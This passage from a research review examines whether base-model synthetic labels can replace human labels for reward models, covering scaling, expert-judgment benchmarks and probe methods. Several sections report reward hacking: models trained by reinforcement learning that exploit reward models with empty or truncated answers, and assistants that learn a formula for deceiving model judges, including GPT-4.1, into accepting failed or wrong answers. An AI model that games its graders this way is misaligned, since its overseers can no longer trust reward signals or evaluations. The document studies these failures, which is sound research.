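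As in ICM, the method scores many examples together. Each prompt contained about 13 solutions with their proposed marks, so the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. The same problem of degenerate labels appeared, because the score could become very high if every solution was marked as having its error in the first step, or if none was marked as having an error. The researchers added a penalty that applied when more than about three quarters of a batch fell into those patterns. They then trained a process reward model to find the marks with the highest joint score.

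Scoring solutions together improved results on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. The trained model's score, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, was 58.3 on school maths problems, compared with 49.8 for the same language model judging each solution separately. On the hardest set, the scores were 39.8 and 26.6. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that the best supervised models may still be better at locating errors.

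A direct comparison used a second process reward model, trained on the same solutions but with human labels. Each model picked the best of eight answers to problems from three maths benchmarks. The model trained without human labels chose a correct answer 60.1% of the time, and the one trained with them 60.0%. Eight other supervised models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the choice of labels made almost no difference. A perfect judge would have scored 69.1%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement with better labels from either source.

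The labels mattered more in reinforcement learning. With the process reward model as the only reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed its training on the unsupervised version and showed no sign of exploiting it. On the version trained with human labels, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, eventually exploited both versions. With the human-label version, it began to give empty or meaningless answers after about 30 iterations. With the unsupervised version, it lasted until about iteration 100, then began to give answers that stopped after a single sensible step.

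This suggests that synthetic labels could have an advantage on the third kind of scale, the length of training against a reward model. Both versions used the same solutions and the same underlying model, so the difference must come from the labels or from the training method, which was reinforcement learning for the unsupervised version and ordinary fine-tuning for the human-label version. Gadetsky and colleagues have not fully explained which of these made the unsupervised version more robust.

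The experiment is also only indirect evidence about base models, because the model that supplied the scores, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had been post-trained, although not on marks for individual steps. All the models trained by reinforcement learning were Qwen models too, and earlier research found that these can improve on benchmarks even when their rewards are random. Their gains in maths are therefore a poor measure of label quality.

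## Does the advantage of synthetic judgments grow with scale?

So far, the evidence mostly points against the advantage growing with scale. Larger models are more accurate judges, but they also learn more from good human labels. In the most direct test, synthetic labels did slightly better than human labels with a weaker model and worse with a stronger one.

### Larger generators

The first trend by model size comes from *Constitutional AI*, which tested pretrained models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about which of two replies to a conversation was better. Anthropic staff had written the replies and ranked them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already chose correctly well over 90% of the time on the first 221 comparisons, so the researchers added 217 harder ones. Larger models did better, especially when they could reason first. The researchers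 extrapolated that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

The forecast was only that the pretrained models would catch up, not that they would gain a growing lead. The test may also have favoured them, because in some of the harder comparisons the evasive reply counted as the worse one, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers had often rewarded evasion.

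Wen and colleagues found a similar trend when they applied ICM to TruthfulQA. ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with Llama 3.1 8B and about as well with Llama 3.1 70B. Golden labels are the ceiling on this test, so ICM with a larger model could match them but not beat them. The consistency rule also leaks correct labels, which may have helped the 70B model more because a stronger model recognises more of the answers that reveal the others.

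Their experiments with Claude are more informative because the competing labels came from people and could lose. They trained reward models on 512 and on 5,000 preference pairs, using either the base model's own labels or production-grade human ones. These are the average results on RewardBench:

| Base model | Accuracy with 512 synthetic labels | Accuracy with 5,000 synthetic labels | 5,000 synthetic against 512 human | 5,000 synthetic against 5,000 human |
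|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63% | 69% | Synthetic ahead by 15.2% | Synthetic slightly ahead |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 74% | 79% | Synthetic ahead by 6% | Human ahead |

The stronger model's labels were clearly better, but their advantage over human labels was smaller in both comparisons. Both models were trained on the same human labels, and Sonnet learned more from them. Synthetic labels improve with scale, but larger reward models also learn more from a given set of human labels.

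Results from two models are weak evidence of a trend with scale, and these two differ in more than size because they come from different generations. Wen and colleagues still expect synthetic labels to beat human labels on tasks where future models are far better than people.

More recent measurements confirm that larger models judge better. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a March 2026 study, trained judges from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their agreement with the reference labels rose steadily with size on four benchmarks, including RewardBench and JudgeBench. Very small judges can be useless. *JudgeProfile* (2026) tested 21 models on 11,765 pairs, and the smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, was right 47.9% of the time. When asked to compare particular qualities of two responses, the two smallest models chose the response shown second about 80% of the time.

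*JudgeSense* (2026) found that going from 8 to 32 billion parameters within the Qwen3 family didn't consistently make judgments more stable when the prompt was reworded. The Claude results also show that a more accurate generator doesn't guarantee a bigger lead over people.

### More labels

A hundredfold price advantage matters only if the extra labels improve the reward model. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and Alpaca, which have over ten times more labelled examples than the original ICM experiments used. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy, little better than guessing, within one or two passes through the data.

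The collapse happened when the model relabelled examples during training, so that new labels came from a model already trained on its earlier ones. Generating one fixed set of labels in advance prevented the collapse, but a large fixed set of bootstrapped labels still worked no better than a small one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a related collapse in a system whose verifier learned only from its own majority votes.

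Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that small training sets mostly elicit what a model can already do, while large ones teach it something new. If a base model labels 75% of examples correctly, golden labels will differ from its guesses on about 500 of 2,000 examples and about 7,500 of 30,000. Labels the model generates itself differ from its first guesses only where a better prompt or a consistency rule changes the answer, so adding more of them mostly repeats judgments it would have made anyway.

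This is the strongest evidence against the bet, but it has limits. Golden labels are more accurate than most labels a developer can buy. On Alpaca they come from people's rankings, so part of the gain there may come from learning the annotators' taste. The researchers also didn't test ICM itself at the larger size. Its original search would need at least 450 million model runs to label 30,000 examples. The fine-tuning variant avoids most of that computation, and reward models trained on its labels were still improving at 5,000 pairs. Wen and colleagues think the improvement would probably continue, since unlabelled data is practically unlimited.

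Even correct labels have sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much M comparisons can improve an assistant. Roughly, the best achievable gain is proportional to

√(min(log M, K))

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows between the new model and the old one. The intuition comes from picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. More comparisons let the developer rank more answers, but exceptional answers are rare.

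In a test of the formula, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and much smaller reward models were trained on those labels. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

Going from 10,000 labels to a million raises the square root of log M by only 22%. A developer who uses the savings from synthetic labels to buy a hundred times as many should therefore expect a modest benefit, which a small systematic error could cancel. The experiment couldn't measure the effect of such errors because it treated the 70B model's judgments as correct by definition.

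### Preferences learned from web text

The benefit of synthetic labels could grow with their number if each label contained information the model lacked. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives such labels inexpensively from the way web documents continue.

They cut mathematical web text into 1,536-token chunks and split each into a 512-token opening and a 1,024-token continuation. The true continuation counts as the better response, and the continuations of other chunks in the same training batch count as worse ones. For example, an opening might give a room's floor dimensions and diagonal and ask for its height. The true continuation works out the height, while a wrong one might solve a different problem about a box. The reward model learns from these comparisons through the same Bradley-Terry formula it would use with human labels.

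A batch of 32 chunks yields 32 × 31, or 992, comparisons. The whole experiment used 11 million tokens, enough for about 7,000 chunks and more than 200,000 comparisons, none of them judged by a person or model. The wrong continuations had to be plausible. Splitting the text mid-sentence kept more neighbouring passages together in a batch, which made the right continuation harder to pick out. This way of splitting raised the average gain on RewardBench 2 from 0.8 points to 7.7.

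Accuracy improved steadily as the amount of text grew. The 7.7-point gain came from a Llama 3.2 3B base model at its best point in training. The model gained 16.1 points on maths and 5.4 on safety, although the training text was all mathematical. These gains are measured against the same model before it had learned to score anything. The finished reward model scored only 36.2, while untrained versions averaged about 26. The best result, 57.0, came from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which had already been post-trained. That score is near the bottom of the range for the strong reward models in the earlier RewardBench 2 comparison.

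Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen-based reward model to train assistants with reinforcement learning. This raised Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 26.8% to 42.0%. Two reward models built from 26 million curated pairs raised it to 41.9% and 43.9%. But the Qwen-based model raised it to 39.9% even before the reward model was trained on web text, when its scores came from a randomly initialised final layer. Training the reward model on web text therefore added only about 2 of the 15 points.

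Knowing which passage continues a document also differs from knowing which of two complete answers is better, because a persuasive but false argument can continue coherently. The experiment shows that a model can learn some useful judgment from text without labels, but it includes no comparable curve for human labels and tests only small amounts of text. Fan and colleagues present the method as a way to make human feedback cheaper and apply it more widely, and they say it is not a replacement.

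### Fifteen million forum votes

Human labels can also be plentiful when they are free, as with the StackExchange votes Wang and colleagues used to train their reward model, WorldPM.

On questions with definite answers, whether more data helped depended on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model didn't improve on any of the six tests. The 7-billion model improved on two but got worse on some harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all six. Adding labels may therefore help little until the reward model is large enough to learn from them.

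The tests of subjective preference, where more votes didn't help, took their labels from Chatbot Arena's users, trained annotators and GPT-4. Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy on the second group kept rising and the model relied less on length. This improvement can look like a failure on a test that rewards long answers. After the researchers adjusted for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B one on most of these tests, but more votes still didn't help.

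The length result shows that more data can reduce a bias if the data contains enough counterexamples. A synthetic judge that nearly always prefers the longer answer wouldn't supply enough of them, however many pairs it labelled.

Training on the votes first also reduced the need for other labels. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a plain 7B model on about 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, it scored 88.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions. Fine-tuning WorldPM on the same pairs raised the score to 96.4%, slightly above the 95.9% that the plain model reached with 800,000 pairs from another collection. Although this was one of the larger gains, it weakens the cost argument for synthetic judgments, which depends on developers having to pay for every human label.

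### Longer training

Longer training risks over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI without collecting new human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true human preferences and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels and optimised an assistant against each one.

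The true score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the curve was

true gain = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. With more answers to choose from, the reward model increasingly picks ones that it overrates. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

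Larger reward models and more labels both led to better true scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't.

Gao and colleagues' labels were synthetic but correct by construction, so the decline came only from what the smaller reward models had failed to learn. In practice, an assistant can also exploit the generator's mistakes. The decline may then stay hidden if the generator also grades the finished assistant, as in Dubois and colleagues' experiment.

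In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its labels. When the judges gave scores without reasoning, assistants trained against them earned ever higher rewards, but the assistants' gold-standard scores eventually fell. Assistants trained against judges that reasoned first got very high gold-standard scores. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned worked better in training than a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't, although the two kinds of judge had shown similar agreement with the gold standard.

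But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the assistants had learned a formula for deceiving model judges. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a creative writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both model graders therefore gave much higher scores to answers that a human reader would have considered failures.

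Maths problems make such failures easier to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on GSM8K with a fixed model judge's verdict as the reward. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters after 150 training steps, on problems it hadn't trained on:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
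|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

A larger judge limited the damage, but no judge clearly improved the model's accuracy. Rewarding correct answers directly didn't clearly help this model either, so the judges weren't the only obstacle. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gained 5.4 points from rewards for correct answers, but no judge clearly improved it.

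Some of the accepted errors were simple. In one problem, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model set up the sum correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer. Judges of similar size also differed a lot. Late in training, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% of the 0.5B model's wrong answers, while an 8B Llama judge accepted 76% and a 7B OLMo judge accepted 89%.

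The known remedies for over-optimisation are only partial. Combining several reward models reduces it but does not eliminate it, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

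Some results on longer training favour synthetic labels. For example, Gadetsky and colleagues found that training runs with synthetic labels were more durable. In the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, the assistant trained on synthetic labels also learned faster, with a 2.5-fold speedup on chat. But that experiment ended in a tie, so the faster start did not lead to a growing advantage.

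## How close do models come to the judgment of real experts?

A model that judges better than crowdworkers may still fall well short of specialists. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 language datasets with human judgments. The 11 models they tested generally agreed better with non-experts than with experts, an early sign of such a gap. But the experts and non-experts had mostly judged different tasks, so some of the difference could be because the experts' tasks were harder.

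Later studies compared newer models with researchers, journal editors and doctors. Models did worst at predicting which research ideas specialists would value. They did much better when a written standard or an experimental result determined the right answer.

### Research proposals in AI safety

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. The labels came from a careful procedure:

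1. Four researchers separately read the three proposals for a prompt, score each from 1 to 5 and report how confident they are.
2. The four split into two pairs. The members of each pair discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.
3. Two proposals enter the test only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference becomes the golden label.
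4. No proposal may appear in more than ten comparisons.

This produced 92 comparisons. Going by the length of the sessions, scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour per usable label.

Without these steps the labels would have been nearly worthless, because the researchers' initial preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68% among strongly confident preferences, and requiring a two-point gap added about 15 percentage points more. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which were easy to fix. Another 44% came from different expectations about what would work, or different views of how much importance, novelty and tractability should count.

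Baig and colleagues estimated how well a researcher would do on the finished test by comparing the golden labels with scores from the two researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the labeller. The scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and errors are independent, these rates imply that each researcher is right about 87% of the time and the model about 64%.

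The researchers had an advantage over the models because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model answered alone. Their 77% is therefore a standard for researchers after discussion, on comparisons that one of them found clear.

### What 92 comparisons can show

With 92 comparisons, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons involve only 50 proposals. The gap between the models and the researchers is probably real, but the ranking of the models means little. If 19 models had all guessed independently, the best of them would have scored close to 60% on average.

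Other results suggest that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. It also got 69% right on the 74 comparisons between proposals written for different prompts, which implies that it got only about four right of the 18 comparisons between proposals for the same prompt.

Baig and colleagues trace part of this failure to the prompt. The instructions told both researchers and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the prompt, but the models did so anyway. Hiding the prompt improved their accuracy on those 18 comparisons by 17 points. As with expert personas, the cause may be training to follow instructions, which a base model hasn't had.

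Adding worked examples to the scoring instructions did not reliably help. It raised Kimi K3 from 59% to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggest that they often learned shortcuts from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Strong general ability didn't guarantee a good score either. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of multi-step practical work, but Baig and colleagues found that both were near chance at predicting these researchers' preferences.

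### What journals decided

Few developers could afford a large training set if each label took an hour of expert time. Gong and colleagues avoided this cost by training models on decisions that journals had already made. They reduced each article to a pitch that gave its research question and theory, without methods, results or names. They then trained the models to predict which of four prestige tiers the article's journal belonged to.

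Their main test used 120 pitches from management research, 30 from each tier. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members judged eight pitches each. Eleven frontier models judged all 120, using a prompt based on experts' criteria. The researchers also fine-tuned four models on 4,479 other pitches, each labelled with its tier. In a separate test of 300 pairs, some of the models had to pick the pitch from the higher tier.

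| Judge | Correct tier out of four | Correct choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Frontier models | 31.1% on average | 74.0–78.7% for three of them |
| Individual experts | 36.2% on average | |
| Majority of experts | 41.6% | |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 59.2% | |

The most accurate judge of tiers, Qwen3-4B, is a small model that took about an hour to fine-tune on one high-end chip. In seven other social sciences, the best fine-tuned model for each field scored between 55.0% and 85.5%, but no human experts took those tests.

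Models fine-tuned on recorded decisions beat the expert panel partly because the experts drew the lines between tiers in different places. Their agreement on the exact tier was 0.047, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Adding ratings made little difference, since a panel of 174 junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch and their majority was right 40.8% of the time, about the same as the experts' majority with roughly three. Fine-tuning, by contrast, could use thousands of decisions by editors and referees who had read whole papers.

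The test also favoured the fine-tuned models because, unlike the experts, they had been trained on journal tiers, the same kind of label the test used as correct answers. An editor who recognised an excellent idea from an obscure journal would have been marked wrong for rating it highly. The result therefore shows that the models predict where a study appeared better than experts do. It is weaker evidence that they recognise good research, and Gong and colleagues treat the tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work.

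The frontier models were instead too lenient. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in a single tier. Gong and colleagues link this to preference training. If they are right, a base model should be less lenient, but the experiment can't confirm this because even their "untuned" models had already been post-trained as assistants.

Leniency matters less for preference labels, because a judge that overrates everything can still put two responses in the right order. The results on the pairs support this, since fine-tuned GPT-4.1 led the three frontier models by about 6 to 10 points, a much smaller gap than on the four tiers. GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% on the pairs before fine-tuning, so it evidently had much of the skill already. Part of what fine-tuning taught it may have been where journals set their thresholds.

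Some of what the smaller models learned may also have been superficial. When the researchers shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 dropped only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the smaller GPT-4.1-nano dropped from 57.5% to 33.3%. Older training data was also less useful. A Qwen model trained on articles published between 2015 and 2020 scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which the researchers attribute to rising standards.

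### Seven hundred thousand citation pairs

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* used far more recorded decisions but reported a much smaller lead over prompted models. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, trains a model on 720,341 pairs of papers. The model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them, and predicts which paper has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

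This training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 69.7% to 82.7% on 1,000 test pairs. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% with a prompt alone. The difference is within sampling error, although GPT-5.4 may have learned from its training text how the field received these papers, which date from 2024 or earlier. On papers from 2025, the Qwen model scored 83.1%. The models were compared only with other models, so the results don't show how either would do against an experienced scientist.

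Adding more of these human records kept improving accuracy, unlike adding more of the self-generated labels that Shrivastava and colleagues tested. Each doubling of the number of pairs raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Accuracy also rose with model size, from 61.9% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% for one with 32 billion.

The two projects' results conflict on whether models can reach this kind of judgment through written reasoning. Gong and colleagues also rewarded a model for correct answers after written reasoning, and it reached only 40.3%, well below direct training on the labels. They suggest that the standards are tacit, which fits Spangher and colleagues' finding that written criteria captured less of the shared preference in peer review than in law. In the other project, however, reinforcement learning with written reasoning worked well for citations.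 The tasks and training setups differ too much to say which result is the exception.

### Do citations or acceptances measure quality?

Citations arrive years after the judgment they are meant to represent, and Gong and colleagues object that they also depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* acknowledges that some important papers attract few citations at first. Journal tiers avoid the delay in citations but make prestige part of the label.

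The citation judge learned something broader than citation counts. It chose the paper with better peer-review scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. It also beat the untrained model when both papers in a pair were linked to the same faculty member, so famous names can't explain all of its advantage. But it was almost as good at predicting which paper would get more attention online (86.3%), and a judge that had learned only which topics were fashionable might do well on citations, peer review and online attention alike.

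The researchers then used a smaller citation judge as the reward for training a model to propose research ideas. Three frontier models compared the new ideas with those from the same model before training and chose the new ones 81.5% of the time. When the reward came from a judge that wasn't trained on the citation data, they chose the new ideas 73.0% of the time. Most of the measured improvement therefore didn't depend on the citations. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ideas were good.

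Another possible standard is the work a field goes on to publish. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (*IdeaTaste*, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This test penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, so it measures how well a model anticipates a field more than how well it could improve one.

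### Spotting a flawed experiment

Experts should find it easier to agree on whether an experiment can test its hypothesis than on whether the research is worth doing, because the first question is narrower. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, with the results removed. The golden labels come from the reviewers' soundness scores. The benchmark includes only papers on which reviewers largely agreed, and leaves out those with middling scores.

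With a standard prompt, 12 frontier models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. When told to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but they also recognised only 36.2% of the sound ones, down from 91.8%. The stricter prompt didn't make the models better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The average of their accuracy on the two kinds was about 59% with the standard prompt and 58% with the strict one.

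Some models did better than this average. GPT-5.4 scored about 70% with the standard prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 69% with the strict one. But the strict prompt made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal, so a developer can't assume that a prompt tuned for one model will work for another.

The reviewers had read the complete papers, including the results, and may have penalized flaws that the proposals didn't reveal. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers judged unsound. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study couldn't measure how often two researchers would agree. It shows that the models are too lenient, but doesn't show how far they are behind a human judge.

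### Doctors and other professionals

In medicine, models come closer to professionals' judgment when professionals write the standard and the model only applies it. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write criteria for judging answers in 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might require the answer to recommend emergency care. GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met each criterion. On a shared set of criteria, it agreed with physicians better than the average physician did in five of seven areas.

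Each of those decisions is small, and the physicians supplied the hard part, which was knowing what a good answer should contain. *GDPval* (2025), also from OpenAI, tested a broader judgment. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses, compare finished pieces of work from their own field. An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, and the professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time. This 5-point gap is much smaller than the 17-point gap in the TASTE results. One explanation is that a legal brief or a care plan can contain visible mistakes, whereas the merits of a research proposal depend on results that nobody has yet.

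### When an experiment can settle it

A model has already beaten experts at designing experiments, a kind of research judgment that can be scored by results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or human expert designed each experiment, the same coding agent ran it for every participant, and the participant used the results to design the next one. If one participant reached the same score as another with half the computing time, the benchmark counted the faster participant's experimental judgment as twice as good.

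The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline, which is a harder standard than the average expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of an expert's attempt. With only eight problems, the margin is uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end of that interval puts the model ahead.

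The contrast with the TASTE results suggests that models do better when their judgment can be checked against real outcomes. This may be partly because developers can train models directly on such tasks, without needing anyone's opinion. But the tests also differ in other ways. In TasteVal, the model sees the result of every experiment and can correct a bad choice, while in TASTE it sees two proposals only once. The TASTE labels also record individual researchers' preferences, which are harder to predict than an average of many people's. That may be why prompted models did well on pairs of papers with different citation counts, even though citation counts are no more objective a measure of merit than one researcher's preference.

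A test within a single field separates these possibilities a little better. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers asked 19 models for proposals on American politics and compared them with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist. Doctoral students and AI graders judged the research design and the importance of the question separately, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time, but almost all the frontier models released in 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design. Most models still lost on the importance of the question.

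Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the newer models had the benefit of methods developed since. The models were also writing proposals, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would judge someone else's. Still, the same graders compared the same proposals on both design and question, so differences in format or feedback can't explain why the results for the two differed.

The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may lack a sense of what matters in political science, or that there may be no stable quality for them to learn. In the second case, better elicitation from a base model wouldn't help, and neither would more expert labels, because each new set would mainly reflect whoever supplied it. A developer can still automate research that has a measurable goal, but frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing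 AISafetyResearchBench* that people would then have to decide which measures are worth improving. The political science graders couldn't agree on that kind of judgment.

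## When does a base model judge something other than what was asked?

A base model's labels can be consistent with each other and still measure the wrong quality. When the model labels data without human examples, only a short task description specifies which quality to judge. The labels then tend to follow the most salient concept, the one the model most readily identifies as the subject of the examples. On common benchmarks that concept is usually close to the intended one, but researchers have built datasets in which the two differ.

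### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for ICM, their search for coherent labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and the golden label always favoured that poem. The base model, Llama 70B, received only the instruction to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

The preference for poems about the sun was arbitrary, so the training text gave the model no reason to connect the sun with good poetry, and a larger model would have the same problem. Such a preference has to come from people, but they may not need to label any pairs. A sentence in the prompt saying that poems about the sun are better would probably be enough. Labels matter more when people can't put a preference into words, or haven't noticed that it is unusual.

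A model can also score 50% with labels that aren't random. If it consistently favoured vivid poems, and vivid poems mentioned the sun no more often than others, its labels would match the hidden preference half the time. An assistant trained on those labels would learn to favour vividness instead of the intended quality.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) studied less extreme gaps. They had ICM label survey questions as people in 13 countries would answer them, then gave the labels to a chat model as examples. The chat model predicted each country's most common answer to other questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers. But ICM's labels did not significantly improve the predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and made them worse for Brazil.

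For each of the three countries with the lowest accuracy, the researchers then supplied four real answers to questions on which ICM was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by about 33 points, to 70%, compared with 42% when the four answers were to randomly chosen questions. Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the training text covers some populations thinly, but that can't easily explain why Britain was one of the three countries.

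### Why consistency is not enough

An earlier method shows why logical consistency can't identify the intended concept. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), from 2022, reads a model's internal activations instead of its answers. The researcher presents each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and trains a probe to turn the activations into probabilities. The two probabilities should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. For each question, the training loss is

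[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reduce this loss to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h makes the first term (h − h)², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is zero. This probe therefore has as low a loss as one that always identifies the correct answer.

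The same thing happened in practice. Farquhar and colleagues asked whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. The researchers expected later methods to have similar trouble separating what a model knows from what a character in the text would believe.

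Mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues argue solves this problem, does make ICM more selective, because a rule about word counts scores badly if the base model can't predict the next label from it. But the score is highest for whichever rule the model can infer most easily, and a professor's stated opinion may be easier to infer than the answer to a maths problem.

In some settings, a model's probabilities do favour true answers. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard maths problems as well as deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters, used as an ordinary judge, gave the deceptive solutions higher scores. They then used the same model to measure how much more likely solutions to related problems were together than separately. This measure favoured the honest solutions, perhaps because correct solutions to related problems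 share methods while invented errors have less in common.

### Salient distractors

Canavan and colleagues used the base model Llama 3.1 8B to test how well several newer methods work despite distracting features. They replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which takes much less compute. They also trained CCS probes and simpler probes that use the direction in which the activations differ most. For easy-to-hard generalisation, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would also work on harder questions.

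In one set of experiments, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers added a feature that favoured or marked one of the two at random:

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The prompt mentions that a professor gave this solution's answer | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| The solution has extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Within 5 points |
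| The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The professor's opinion harmed the model's judgments most. In ordinary text a professor is usually right, so a good text predictor should give the opinion some weight. This complicates getting expert judgments from a base model, because the cues that elicit expert writing can also lead the model to defer to an expert who is wrong.

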